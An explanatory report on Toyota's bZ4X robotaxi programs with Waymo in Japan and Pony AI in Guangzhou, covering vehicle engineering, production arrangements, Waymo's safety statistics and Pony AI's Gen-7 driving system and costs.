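# Toyota's bZ4X robotaxi programs with Waymo and Pony AI

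## The parts of a robotaxi service and the companies involved

The Toyota bZ4X is a battery-electric crossover that Toyota sells to private buyers. Since 2026, Toyota has also supplied it as a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver. Two rival self-driving companies have adopted it. The Chinese company Pony AI opened a public service with the car in Guangzhou on 16 November 2026 (Monika, *Pony.ai, Toyota launch public L4 service with Gen-7 bZ4X Robotaxi in Guangzhou*, 2026). Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, will get its own version from a plant in Toyota City. Toyota (2026) announced on 30 October that test operations with that version would begin in Japan in 2027.

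Toyota's bZ4X carries self-driving technology from two competitors, Waymo and Pony AI, and the reason is not obvious. Toyota may be settling into the role of a supplier that sells cars to any self-driving developer. Or it may be hedging by working with several developers until it can tell whose technology works best, or until its own is ready. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that Toyota intends to start making passenger cars in 2028 with a self-driving system based on its own artificial intelligence. The two strategies are still hard to tell apart from the outside in late 2026, but if Toyota is hedging, it would eventually drop all but one system instead of continuing to supply every developer.

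### The layers of the service

A robotaxi service has four layers, and a different company can provide each. The vehicle platform is the car, including its steering, brakes, power supply and body. The driving system is the sensors, computers and software that drive the car. The industry calls this system the "stack", and Waymo's is named the Waymo Driver. The fleet operator charges, cleans, repairs and dispatches the robotaxis. The hailing app is the fourth layer and the one passengers mostly see.

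A ride in Guangzhou uses all of these parts. *Pony.ai и Toyota запустили беспилотное такси в Гуанчжоу* (Савихина, 2026) reports that passengers can book at any hour through Pony AI's app, PonyPilot, or through the general-purpose Chinese apps WeChat and Alipay. GAC Toyota, a joint venture of Toyota and the Chinese carmaker GAC, builds the car on a production line. The passenger unlocks it by Bluetooth and can set the air conditioning beforehand. During the ride, Pony AI's driving system tracks the traffic, plans a path and sends commands to Toyota's steering, brakes and motor. Pony AI and Toyota share the work of charging the car, cleaning it and replacing worn parts. Monika describes this arrangement as combining Pony AI's experience of running fleets with Toyota's dealer network.

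Waymo has divided the layers differently for Tokyo. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* describes a launch with the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu and the hailing platform GO, with bookings through either GO's app or Waymo's. GO will design the service and deal with local taxi firms, according to 环球网's *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (2026). Waymo will supply the driving system and the fleet management software, and Nihon Kotsu will handle daily dispatch, depots and customer support. None of the roles announced so far is Toyota's, so it would provide only the car in Tokyo, whereas in Guangzhou it is also involved in maintenance.

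### What Level 4 requires of a car

Both versions of the bZ4X are intended for Level 4 driving, in which the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped area, and needs no human to take over. The levels are defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International. Each level depends on the roles that the user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle are designed to have in the driving and in the fallback, which is what must happen when a part fails or the car leaves its set conditions. A driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver, because the level depends on the designed roles regardless of what people do in practice.

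The fallback is the demanding part. Standardland's *Level 4 ADS* reproduces the standards wording, under which a Level 4 system must handle the fallback by itself, even if nobody answers when it asks for help. If a steering motor fails at speed, the system can't rely on anyone in the car to take the wheel. Much of the car's engineering follows from this requirement.

A robotaxi's computer must be able to control the car electronically. Toyota had a design for this well before the bZ4X robotaxis existed. Its patent *Vehicle and power supply system of vehicle*, which goes back to a Japanese filing of January 2020, divides a self-driving car into a vehicle platform and an "autonomous driving kit" that an outside developer can attach. The kit produces a driving plan and sends commands in a fixed format to a control interface, which converts them into instructions for the brakes, steering, motor,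 horn and indicators. The interface also sends information such as wheel speed back to the kit. With an interface like this, a carmaker can in principle offer one model to several developers without redesigning the brakes for each. The bZ4X may use a later or different design.

The car also needs redundancy, meaning backup steering, braking, power and computing that keep it controllable when one part fails. Toyota's patent describes two interface boxes, each wired to its own brake system and steering system. If either box fails, the other can still steer and stop the car. Only one box connects to the motor, presumably because the car doesn't need the motor to stop safely.

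In Toyota's design, the developer's kit and the car share a high-voltage battery, but each has its own low-voltage supply and backup, so an electrical fault in the kit does not disable the car's brakes. If the car's main low-voltage supply fails, its backup can power only the brakes, the steering, the mechanism that holds the car still, and the interface, and only for a limited time.

Waymo lists comparable equipment for its own cars, including a second braking system, a second steering motor with separate controllers and power, and two motion-sensing units that check each other. A developer cannot easily add such equipment to a car whose maker has not planned for it. IoT World Today (2022) reported that Daimler Truck worked through more than 1,500 functional requirements covering hardware and software when it prepared its Freightliner trucks for Waymo.

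*A look under our trunk* (CleanTechnica, 2026), by Waymo engineers Satish Jeyachandran and Daniel Rosenband, describes the car's onboard computer as "like two independent engines". Its two halves normally share the work, and each can carry on if the other fails. The computer has to survive constant vibration and the heat of Phoenix, and Waymo connects it directly to the car's liquid cooling. The base car therefore needs spare cooling capacity as well as spare electricity and trunk space.

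Sensors need a clear view and a rigid mount. According to Pappas (2026), in *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ*, Waymo's bZ4X has sensors on the roof, both bumpers, the front fenders, the tailgate and the rear spoiler, and the rest of its bodywork is standard. Because sensors get dirty, Toyota's patent provides for washing fluid or wipers to clean them.

### Factory integration and conversion

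In factory integration, the plant that builds the car also installs the driving system. The alternative is conversion, in which a second plant adds the system to the finished car.

Waymo has so far installed its driving system in cars that were already built. It converts Jaguar I-PACEs at a 239,000-square-foot plant in Mesa, Arizona, which it runs with the car-parts manufacturer Magna, according to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025). Waymo then has to validate the installed system before the car can take passengers. The Ojai, a robotaxi that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo, goes through a longer version of the same process. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis* reports that more than 3,200 had entered the United States by August 2026 despite tariffs of 102.5%. Observers saw more than 500 vehicles at a Mesa integration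 site that month. By contrast, the bZ4X will be assembled and fitted with Waymo's hardware at Toyota's Takaoka plant, which Toyota describes as doing both "under one roof".

Using a single plant should save the cost of a second building, a second workforce and the transport between them. The size of the saving is unclear because neither Toyota's announcement nor Waymo's account of Mesa includes a cost per car. Pony AI reports in *Pony.ai and Toyota Advance Robotaxi Commercialization with Mass-Produced bZ4X Robotaxis* (2026) that the bill of materials for its driving kit, meaning the total cost of the parts, is 70% lower than for the previous generation, but that saving doesn't depend on where the kit is installed. The tariff on the Ojai isn't an argument against conversion either, because it results from where Zeekr builds the car.

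The difference in speed may be smaller than expected. Waymo reports that cars for its Phoenix fleet drive themselves out of the Mesa plant and can pick up their first passengers less than 30 minutes later. It expects the plant to produce tens of thousands of cars a year at full capacity. Conversion still adds time in transit and on a second production line, but a well-run conversion plant need not delay a fleet of a few thousand cars.

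Reliability is probably the better reason to move the work into the car plant. A converter has to open up a car that another company has already wired, sealed and inspected, and each new cable or bracket adds a place where water or vibration can do damage. If one plant does all the work, the same inspections can cover the base car and the added equipment. Pony AI points to this advantage when it describes a robotaxi line that follows the Toyota Production System, Toyota's method of running a factory, and has its own quality control and safety management. Fleet records are needed to tell whether the resulting cars break down less often, and the first of them only began carrying the public in November 2026.

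A carmaker can design a car to receive a driving system without installing that system at its own plant. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026) does not separate the two steps when it contrasts a vehicle "co-developed from the definition stage" with "the retrofit approach". Toyota was preparing cars for other companies' driving systems years before it installed any in its plants. From autumn 2021 it delivered modified Sienna minivans, with a control interface already added, to the American developers Aurora and May Mobility (Toyota, 2022). Pony AI showed its own robotaxi on the same Sienna platform in November 2022, according to AutoTechInsight's *Toyota, Pony.ai demonstrate jointly built robo-taxi at CIIE China* (2022). Toyota was therefore already supplying several developers at once before the bZ4X programs, which slightly supports the view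 of Toyota as a supplier. In the bZ4X programs it also installs the driving systems, which ties it more closely to each developer.

### The companies

**Toyota** is a Japanese carmaker whose group companies build about 10 million vehicles a year, according to Aurora's *Unveiling the Toyota Sienna*. Toyota says its goal in automated driving is to eliminate traffic accidents, and it already sells its own driver-assistance technology across its range.

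**Waymo** began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By March 2026 it was providing over half a million rides a week in 10 American cities, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It is developing one driving system for many kinds of vehicle, an aim Toyota (2025) described when the two companies reached their preliminary agreement.

**Pony AI** runs robotaxis with Toyota in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and also develops self-driving trucks. *Pony.ai's autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company's vehicles had covered more than 100 million kilometres autonomously by August 2026, and that it had opened a commercial service in Zagreb that April. The bZ4X is one of three models that carry its current driving system. Pony AI and Waymo, whose fleet includes Jaguars and Ojais, each work with more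 than one carmaker, and Toyota works with more than one developer.

**GAC Toyota** builds the Pony AI version of the bZ4X in Guangzhou, according to IAA Mobility's *Toyota and Pony.ai Launch Mass Production of the bZ4X Robotaxi* (2026). It is a conventional carmaker with a full range of models. In 2023 it set up a separate robotaxi venture with Pony AI and Toyota's China arm. That venture is easy to mistake for GAC Toyota.

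**Woven by Toyota**, Toyota's software subsidiary, makes the Teammate driver-assistance system and is developing machine-learning safety technology for private cars and mobility services, according to its *AD/ADAS Technology*. Its work therefore overlaps with that of Toyota's robotaxi partners. *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025), also by Woven by Toyota, describes the company's strength in the Waymo collaboration as fitting new technology to the demands of mass production.

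### The bZ4X

Toyota sells the bZ4X as the bZ in North America and as the Bozhi 4X in China, a name that Internet Info Agency (2026) spells BotZhi 4X. The consumer version has one or two electric motors and a 74.7 kWh battery. Pappas gives its maximum range as 505 km on the WLTP test, which European regulators use, and 406 km on the American test. Toyota has not released specifications for the Waymo version. Its range will probably be shorter than the consumer version's, since the computers draw on the same battery and the roof sensors add drag.

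| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Toyota and Pony AI form their partnership | Gasgoo |
| Autumn 2021 | Toyota starts delivering Siennas prepared for other companies' driving systems | Toyota |
| August 2023 | Pony AI, Toyota's China arm and GAC Toyota back a joint robotaxi venture | Gasgoo |
| April 2025 | Pony AI unveils its bZ4X robotaxi; Toyota and Waymo reach a preliminary agreement | Pony AI; Toyota |
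| February 2026 | The first mass-produced Pony AI bZ4X leaves the line in Guangzhou | Pony AI |
| 30 October 2026 | Toyota and Waymo announce the Japanese-built bZ4X robotaxi | Toyota |
| 16 November 2026 | Pony AI's bZ4X begins public service in Guangzhou | Monika |

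## The Waymo program: bZ4X robotaxis built in Japan

On 30 April 2025, Toyota and Waymo announced a preliminary agreement to "explore a collaboration", which Toyota still called "potential". They hoped to develop "a new autonomous vehicle platform" but named no model, factory or date. They would also look at using Waymo's technology in cars for private buyers. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, came closest to describing a robotaxi program when she said she looked forward to bringing Toyota's vehicles into Waymo's ride-hailing fleet.

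The companies disclosed little more for eleven months. Then on 27 March 2026 Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told reporters in Tokyo that Waymo planned to work with Toyota in Japan and that the two were "exploring together what we can do". *Will Tokyo Be Waymo's First Toyota Market?*, an article in the industry newsletter The Autonomy Economy, took the remark as a sign that the companies had moved from exploring to designing a vehicle. Panigrahi's words alone don't support that, but the article was probably right, since a car that Toyota could assign to a factory in October must have been in development by the spring.

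### The terms of October 2026

The announcement of 30 October 2026 provided most of the missing details about robotaxis but added little about the work on private cars.

| Term | April 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | "A new autonomous vehicle platform" | The bZ4X |
| Factory | None named | Takaoka plant, Toyota City |
| First operations | No date | Japan, 2027 |
| Later markets | None named | The United Kingdom and other Waymo markets |
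| Cars for private buyers | To explore | To go on exploring |

The phrase "new autonomous vehicle platform" suggested a purpose-built vehicle, but the bZ4X was already on sale. The companies have not explained whether the bZ4X is the platform they meant or a quicker substitute. One practical advantage of the bZ4X was that Toyota already knew it could carry a Level 4 system, because GAC Toyota had been building Pony AI's version since February 2026.

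Toyota's announcement describes the work at Takaoka only up to the installation of Waymo's hardware. Waymo presumably has to validate each car afterwards, as it does at Mesa, but neither company has said where that will happen or whose staff will do it.

Building the car in Japan suits the first two markets, Britain and Japan. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* notes that both use right-hand-drive cars, so the Takaoka plant can send the same layout to either. Traffic keeps to the right in most of Waymo's other markets, including its American cities and Madrid and Toronto, where it is preparing to open. Those places would need a left-hand-drive version for as long as the car keeps a steering wheel.

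Toyota is also changing the cabin. The robotaxi will have automatic doors, a powered liftgate and ambient lighting, and Toyota highlights the rear legroom. The automatic doors matter most because if a passenger leaves an ordinary door open, the taxi has no driver to close it and can't leave.

The companies' public remarks suggest that Waymo is the customer and Toyota the supplier. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said "we chose Toyota" for the safety, reliability and quality of its cars. Hiroki Nakajima, an executive vice president of Toyota, said his company was grateful to be chosen and described the cars as reaching the public through Waymo's service. Polite remarks in a press release are weak evidence of either company's strategy, but Toyota did not present the robotaxi as its own service or claim any part in the driving system. It mentioned Woven by Toyota only in connection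 with a further project on how Waymo's data and technology could make roads safer for other road users.

The companies have not disclosed:

- how many cars Toyota will build, or by when
- the price of a car
- the cities where the cars will run
- the length of the contract
- whether either side has promised the other any exclusivity

The phrase "high-volume" vehicles in the English text describes the bZ4X as a model, not the size of the order. The corresponding Japanese word, 量産車, means a mass-produced car.

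The most interesting unknown about Toyota's strategy is whether it promised Waymo exclusivity. Toyota can't have promised to supply only Waymo worldwide, because Pony AI opened its public service with the bZ4X 17 days after the announcement. It could still have promised Waymo exclusivity in Japan or Britain, which would make Toyota look less like an open supplier and more like a company assigning one developer to each region. Pappas described the car on 3 November but reported no new terms, and none appears to have come out since.

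### What will start in 2027

Toyota published its announcement in English and Japanese on the same day, and the two versions differ slightly on the plans for 2027. In the English version, the companies will begin initial operations "to test and validate" a fleet of bZ4Xs. The Japanese version, *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), uses the phrase 試験・検証を含む初期運行, or "initial operations including testing and validation". This wording makes testing only one part of the operations, which leaves room for passenger rides in the same year.

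The subheadings add to the confusion. The English one says the companies will start scaling up the fleet in 2027, which is an odd way to describe a year for testing. The Japanese one says only that the bZ4Xs Waymo will use as robotaxis will start running in Japan.

News outlets interpreted the plans differently. Jiji Press reported that Toyota would launch Japan's first driverless taxis in 2027. News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, based on a Japanese television report, also reported that a service would start that year, but that the companies had not decided where. By contrast, Moon (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, reported a year of testing.

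Moon's reading is safer. In both versions of the announcement, the companies commit to testing bZ4Xs in Japan in 2027 but give no date for the first paying passenger. Jiji's "first" is also broader than Toyota's, which covers only a service using mass-produced cars made in Japan. Toyota's claim would still hold if another driverless service opened earlier with imported cars.

### The Tokyo launch plan

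On 14 September 2026, six weeks before the Toyota announcement, Waymo made a separate agreement with Nihon Kotsu and GO to prepare a commercial driverless service in Tokyo. Waymo intends to carry its first public passengers there without a driver in 2027. The date depends on approval from national and local authorities, and on Waymo finishing the validation of its technology and of the three companies' joint operations. The service will open with a fleet of unstated size and grow gradually to around 100 vehicles in key neighborhoods.

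Preparations began in December 2024, when the three companies announced their partnership. Asia Business Daily's *Google Waymo Robotaxi Enters Japan... "Great Help for Super-Aged Society"* reported at the time that Waymo would bring Jaguar I-PACEs to Tokyo, where Nihon Kotsu's drivers would first drive them manually through districts such as Minato and Shinjuku to gather data. According to Waymo, the manual driving began in April 2025 and covered both wide arterial roads and narrow local streets. The cars later began driving themselves, with trained Nihon Kotsu crew behind the wheel.

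No announcement identifies the 100 vehicles as bZ4Xs. Waymo did not name a model in September, and Toyota did not mention Nihon Kotsu, GO or Tokyo's taxi service in October. Several details suggest that the Tokyo service will open with a different car, although both plans involve Waymo robotaxis in Japan in 2027. Waymo has done its Tokyo testing in Jaguars, and the bZ4Xs will be in testing the same year the service is due to open. In English, Toyota also called its partnership a milestone in the "expansion" of a driverless service in Japan, which makes more sense if the service already exists when the Toyotas arrive.

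The newsletter The Autonomy Economy had predicted this sequence in April, with Jaguars opening the service and Toyotas gradually replacing them. This was only its opinion, but the evidence so far favors it. News On Japan's report that the companies had not decided where to run the bZ4Xs also supports it, because Waymo had already chosen Tokyo by then. The cars might even go to another Japanese city first. Toyota may therefore have no vehicle in Waymo's Tokyo service when it opens.

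The dates are also uncertain. The same newsletter reported that Panigrahi said in March 2026 that a Tokyo launch could be ready within a few months, which it took to mean July or August. By September, Waymo was aiming for 2027.

A Tokyo fleet of a hundred cars would not by itself justify installing Waymo's hardware at the Takaoka plant, because finished bZ4Xs could have been converted in a workshop instead. The plan makes commercial sense only if both companies expect to need many more cars, so it depends heavily on Britain and the other markets, for which they have given no numbers.

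### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has a much longer public safety record than a new entrant could offer Toyota. In the October announcement, Dolgov described Waymo's cars as "up to 20x safer than human drivers" for serious crash injuries. He was drawing on Waymo's published safety data, which cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark would predict, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The totals include all crashes that meet these definitions, regardless of fault.

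The benchmark is Waymo's estimate of how average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same places. Waymo starts with police crash records and the number of miles people drive in each area. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways, and calculates how many vehicles crash per million miles. It then adjusts the city-wide rate to give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

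Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Waymo's own crash data comes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every driverless operator. The reporting threshold is so low that in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Comparing all these collisions with police records would therefore make Waymo's cars look much worse than they are. Waymo focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which it considers more relevant to safety, and publishes its comparisons for minor collisions separately.

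Waymo's advantage over human drivers does not depend very much on the correction for unreported crashes, which raises the human crash rate and rests on a national estimate that may not fit each city. With the correction, the human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo applies no correction to the figures for serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there.

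Another weakness of the 95% figure is that it rests on few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, which implies about 58 expected and 3 that happened. Three more would have cut Dolgov's "20x" to about 10x, which is still a very large gap. The multiple also applies only to serious injuries. For injuries of all kinds, Waymo's crash rate is between five and six times lower than the human rate.

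Waymo does its own analysis, so outside checks are useful. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published an earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when Waymo had covered 56.7 million miles. Insurance claims provide a check independent of police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes work by Di Lillo and colleagues, who found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% against people driving the newest generation of cars, so better brakes and other modern equipment can't explain much of the gap.

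*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, using reports from every operator that files with NHTSA. The pattern it finds is consistent with Waymo's findings, but the method doesn't use mileage, so it can't measure crash rates.

### Why Japan needs its own validation

All of this evidence is American, and even within the United States Waymo's advantage varies a good deal from one area to another.

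| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Most of the variation comes from the human drivers, whose benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. If drivers in Tokyo have fewer injury crashes per mile than drivers in San Francisco, Waymo could drive equally well in both cities and still show a smaller reduction in Tokyo. To find out, Waymo would need a new benchmark from Japanese police records, with a Japanese estimate of how many crashes go unreported.

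The Robot Report notes that Waymo's system also has to adapt to left-hand traffic and to one of the world's most densely populated cities. Left-hand traffic changes driving at intersections, where Waymo's safety record is strongest. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and that difference accounts for nearly half of all the injury crashes it avoided. In Japan, the turn across oncoming traffic is a right turn, and a car entering a two-way road meets the nearest traffic from the right. Waymo's software may adapt to these reversals without much trouble, but its American driving record can't show whether it has.

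Waymo built up its record in other cars, and the bZ4X will have its own brakes, steering and sensor positions. Even after driving Tokyo's streets in a Jaguar, Waymo's system will have to be adapted to the bZ4X's stopping distance and its sensors' view around the corners of the body. Testing the Jaguars in Tokyo first lets Waymo deal with the unfamiliar roads before it changes cars, which is another reason to take "test and validate" literally.

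Crash statistics from Japan will come too late to guide the launch. If 100 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 5 million miles in total. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes at the average American benchmark rate, and Waymo's cars would have three or four at their American rate. About a year of full operation could therefore show whether Waymo's advantage on injury crashes holds in Japan. Human drivers would have only about one serious crash over the same distance, so a fleet of that size would need many years to test the 95% figure. Atlanta's data are currently too sparse for the same reason, since Waymo has had no serious crashes there but human drivers would be expected to have had only about two.

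Until then, Waymo has to rely on supervised driving, simulation and the safety framework it used before opening in 15 American cities. It told Japanese reporters in March that its system also checks that each planned move is safe before the car makes it. Japanese authorities will have to decide whether all this is enough before Waymo carries passengers without a driver.

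## The Pony AI program: bZ4X robotaxis built in China

Toyota's partnership with Pony AI is about six years older than its agreement with Waymo. As Monika recounts, it began in 2019, and the partners built several generations of Level 4 cars on the Sienna minivan and models from Lexus, Toyota's luxury brand, before the bZ4X. Toyota also prepared the Sienna for Aurora and May Mobility.

The Toyota Sienna robotaxi used Pony AI's sixth-generation driving system. Gabriella reports in *Pony.ai’s Sienna-based Robotaxi approved for paid services in Guangzhou* that the vehicle gained approval for paid rides in Nansha, a district in the south of Guangzhou. Passengers booked it through Pony AI's app or OnTime, GAC Group's ride-hailing platform. Pony AI had already carried paying passengers in Nansha when it chose the district for the bZ4X.

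### How the companies divided the engineering

The Lexus and Sienna robotaxis were ordinary models that engineers adapted for self-driving. For the bZ4X, the companies began working together while they were still deciding what the robotaxi had to do. Pony AI based requirements for the car on its technology and its experience running fleets. The companies then developed and validated the driving system and the vehicle platform together.

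Accounts differ slightly on who worked on the car's redundancy, parts reliability and cabin controls. Monika describes this as joint work, while 陈 (2026) credits Toyota in *小马智行与丰田量产Robotaxi广州接单 L4自动驾驶加速运营落地*. Both could be right if Toyota engineered the parts and the partners tested them together.

The companies have not published Pony AI's requirements. A fleet operator might specify, for example, how many times a day the doors must open and close, or how long the backup brakes must stay powered while the car pulls over. A carmaker designing for private buyers would have less reason to specify either.

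Toyota launched the consumer bZ4X in 2022, according to ClubAlfa's *Toyota’s robotaxi gamble*. When the partners announced their joint venture in 2023, Toyota had already settled the car's body, battery and basic layout. The claim that the car was designed for Level 4 "from the definition stage" can therefore apply only to the robotaxi version, which is more than a conversion but much less than a purpose-built vehicle, because the partners could still change the controls, the wiring and the cabin.

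Pony AI paid for at least some of the engineering. Its results for the third quarter of 2026, published in Hong Kong as *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), show research spending of $53.1 million, excluding share-based pay, down from $56.1 million a year earlier. The company says spending fell mainly because its seventh-generation vehicles had raised custom development fees in 2025. It doesn't say who received the fees, which cover cars from other makers as well as Toyota's.

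The redundant controls are probably the easiest part of this work for Toyota to reuse for Waymo, and reusing them would lower Toyota's costs as a supplier. Toyota has not disclosed whether the Waymo version uses the same controls or whether Pony AI has any rights over them.

### The Gen-7 driving system

Pony AI presented its seventh-generation driving system, "Gen-7", at the Shanghai motor show in April 2025 on three cars: the bZ4X, the Arcfox Alpha T5 from the Chinese carmaker BAIC, and GAC's Aion V. The system came at the end of a two-year effort called the Kunlun Project, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025).

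ClubAlfa counts 34 sensors on the robotaxi, including:

- 14 cameras
- 9 lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses
- 4 radars

Seven more sensors are of other kinds. ClubAlfa, a motoring site, is a weak source for technical data, so these counts are less certain than the other figures here. Cameras can read traffic lights and signs, lidar works in the dark, and radar copes best with heavy rain. With all three, the car can still detect its surroundings when conditions block one kind of sensor. The companies claim that the robotaxi can handle heavy rain, night driving and congestion.

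ClubAlfa gives the sensors' range as 650 metres, which a car covers in 39 seconds at 60 km/h and almost 20 seconds at 120 km/h. That is far more distance than a car needs to stop, but a maximum range usually applies to large, easily visible objects, not to a child between parked cars.

Pony AI makes its own automotive-grade controllers, the PonyCarrier series, and the bZ4X presumably uses one as its computer. The company did not name the computer's chips or give their processing power in its 2026 announcements about the car.

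Pony AI describes the system's core components as 100% automotive-grade. Automotive-grade parts meet the car industry's standards for heat, cold, vibration and long service, which ordinary computer hardware does not have to meet. The description covers only core components, so other parts may fall short of those standards. Pony AI designed the system to last 10 years or 600,000 kilometres. A robotaxi would probably reach the distance limit first, because at 300 kilometres a day it would cover 600,000 in about five and a half years.

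The system has its own backups in addition to the car's. Pandaily's *Pony.ai Robotaxi* reports more than 20 redundant systems and more than 1,000 monitoring checks. These totals alone are weak evidence of safety, because one well-designed backup protects better than several that can fail for the same reason. Pony AI's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, argues for a more useful standard, that a Level 4 car should keep its core driving functions and pull over safely after an unexpected hardware or software fault. Passengers can also press a physical emergency button to reach remote assistance.

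Pony AI trains its driving software in two stages. The software first learns basic driving skills. It then practises in PonyWorld, a traffic simulation, where it tries different decisions and improves them according to the results. The company argues that this reinforcement learning is the only way to get beyond the limits of human driving data and prepare for rare dangers. *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026) describes a newer version, PonyWorld 2.0, that finds where the software performs badly and guides the collection of more data on those situations.

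The same technology runs on all three Gen-7 cars and on Pony AI's light truck. Driving data from a bZ4X can therefore improve the software in cars that Toyota's competitors build.

### What the 70% cost reduction covers

The driving kit's bill of materials is 70% lower than the previous generation's. That figure covers the sensors, computer and other hardware in the kit, but not the base car, installation labor, software development, charging, repairs or remote staff. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai, Toyota's Mass-Produced Robotaxi Rollout Marks Dawn of Large-Scale Commercialization* describes the same saving as a cut in "total hardware kit cost".

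The effect on the total cost of a robotaxi depends on the old kit's share of that cost. A 70% saving on the kit would reduce the total by 35% if the kit made up half of it, or by about 23% if it made up a third. These figures are only illustrations, because Pony AI has given the percentage saving but not the kit's cost.

The 70% saving was an estimate when Pony AI announced it in April 2025, months before production of the three Gen-7 models began. The company gave the same percentage in February 2026, when the first bZ4X came off the line. The saving is plausible because mass-produced automotive parts are cheaper than specialist equipment and one kit fits several models. But an unchanged percentage doesn't show what the kits have cost since production began. It also applies to Gen-7 generally, so it isn't evidence that the bZ4X is cheap.

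Pony AI has given one cost figure for a complete car. In April 2026 it said it expected its 2027 robotaxi for the Chinese market to cost less than 230,000 yuan (about $34,000), including the base vehicle and the kit. It compared this with the higher starting price of a Chinese-built Tesla Model 3. The company did not identify the robotaxi's model, so the figure may be for a cheaper car than the bZ4X.

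The company also says the lower kit cost helped its robotaxis break even in two cities. 虎嗅's *小马智行* (2026) dates this to November 2025 in Guangzhou and February 2026 in Shenzhen, and notes that the calculation includes each car's direct costs but not head-office research and expansion. The bZ4X began carrying the public months after both dates, so Pony AI achieved these results with other cars.

### Production and road testing

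On 9 February 2026, Pony AI announced that the first mass-produced bZ4X robotaxi had left the production line. GAC Toyota built it on its fifth line in Guangzhou. Gasgoo describes a dedicated robotaxi line that GAC Toyota and Pony AI developed together, which may be part of the fifth line or another name for it. ClubAlfa reports that Toyota builds the bZ4X for global markets at its Motomachi plant in Japan. The robotaxis will come from two other plants, GAC Toyota's in Guangzhou for Pony AI and Takaoka for Waymo.

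By 24 April, Pony AI had a permit to test the bZ4X on public roads in Guangzhou, and public service began almost seven months later. The Aion V had gone from road tests to service faster. Pony AI announced the Aion V's road tests in June 2025, in *Pony.ai Accelerates Gen-7 Robotaxi Deployment with Road Testing Launch in China's Guangdong* (2025). Both the Aion V and the Arcfox were carrying passengers that November, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's Gen-7 Robotaxi fleet goes into operation in Guangzhou, Shenzhen* (2025).

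The bZ4X thus took longer to reach the public than the Aion V, although by then its driving system had been in service on two other models. Pony AI has not explained why. Its engineers may have needed time to adjust the software to another car's brakes and steering, or the company may have prioritized cars already in service. Waymo will also be moving an established system into the bZ4X, and Pony AI's experience suggests that this may not be quick.

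### The Guangzhou service

Since 16 November 2026, passengers have been able to book the bZ4X around the clock through PonyPilot, WeChat or Alipay. The service is available only in Nansha, Савихина reports. Toyota's China arm calls the car Toyota's first mass-produced battery-electric robotaxi, according to 东方财富网's *丰田与小马智行合作车型铂智4X Robotaxi在广州开启示范运营* (2026).

Pony AI had recently joined its separate zones in Nansha and central Guangzhou into one service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, and passengers can ride between the two. The bZ4X has started only in Nansha, so Pony AI presumably uses other models for those longer trips. Starting in one district is a sensible way to introduce a car, but it limits how many bZ4Xs the service can use at first.

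Pony AI titled its press release *Pony.ai and Toyota Launch Fully Driverless Commercial Services with Gen-7 bZ4X Robotaxi* (2026), while Toyota's China arm called the service a "demonstration operation". These descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because the Sienna's permit in Nansha was also for commercial demonstration and allowed Pony AI to charge for rides.

Schock (2026), in *Pony.ai und Toyota starten bZ4X-Robotaxi in Guangzhou*, asked whether safety staff still ride in the cars, because a spring report had mentioned them in some regions. Two days after the launch, Pony AI told investors that all three Gen-7 models were in fully driverless commercial operation. This answers the question clearly, but it comes from the company rather than an independent observer.

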